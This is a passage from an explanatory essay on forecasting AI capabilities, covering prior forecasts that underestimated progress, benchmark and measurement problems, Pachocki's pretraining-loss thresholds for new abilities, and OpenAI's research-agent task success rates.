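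These forecasts, like the one in the September 2024 test, all predicted slower progress than occurred. Making every new forecast faster to correct for this would be risky, because the cases are few, overlap in time and concern related events. Extending the growth of pretraining compute to GPT-5 would have produced an error in the opposite direction, because the company found another way to improve its models.

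Forecasting performance on specific benchmarks adds further steps, and at each one a relation found in earlier models can fail. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) first predicts a model's rating in public comparisons from its release date, then uses that rating to predict how well an agent built on the model will perform. It makes separate forecasts for agents with basic tools and prompts and for agents with highly developed ones. The forecasts can be accurate only if ratings keep rising at the same pace and keep the same relation to agent performance.

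Scoring forecasts also requires measurements that stay comparable over time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, but the attempt failed because few records linked a model's capabilities to the resources used to build it, and because benchmarks and testing methods kept changing. Many apparently separate observations also came from the same few sources. Some of the uncertainty in forecasts across generations therefore comes from flaws in the historical record, and better measurement could reduce it.

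### Knowing that something will appear, but not what

Pachocki still considers pretraining loss a good guide to when new abilities will emerge. His examples are these:

| Log-perplexity | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | a later model | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | future models | further major abilities, not yet identified |

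If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability that a model gives to the right token rises from 37% at a loss of 0.99 to 47% at a loss of 0.76. That modest increase gives no indication of mathematical ability. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels, and he writes of the next ones, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

His forecast that major abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70 is therefore an extrapolation from a few past cases. It gives a rough condition for when to expect them but names no ability that anyone could test for now. The condition is also hard to apply to other companies' models, because they use different training data and test texts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI made the same objection. Pachocki expects smaller improvements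 in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the lowest loss they could reach, but no one knows what that loss is.

He also expects that AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, comparable to its recent results in mathematics. People will be able to check this forecast because it includes a field and a possible date. But his argument is mainly an analogy with mathematics, and he notes that deep learning relies more on experiments.

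OpenAI's measurements of its own research agents show why success in one part of a field may not carry over to another. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An accurate forecast of the average success rate could still mispredict success on the task that determines how soon the next model arrives.
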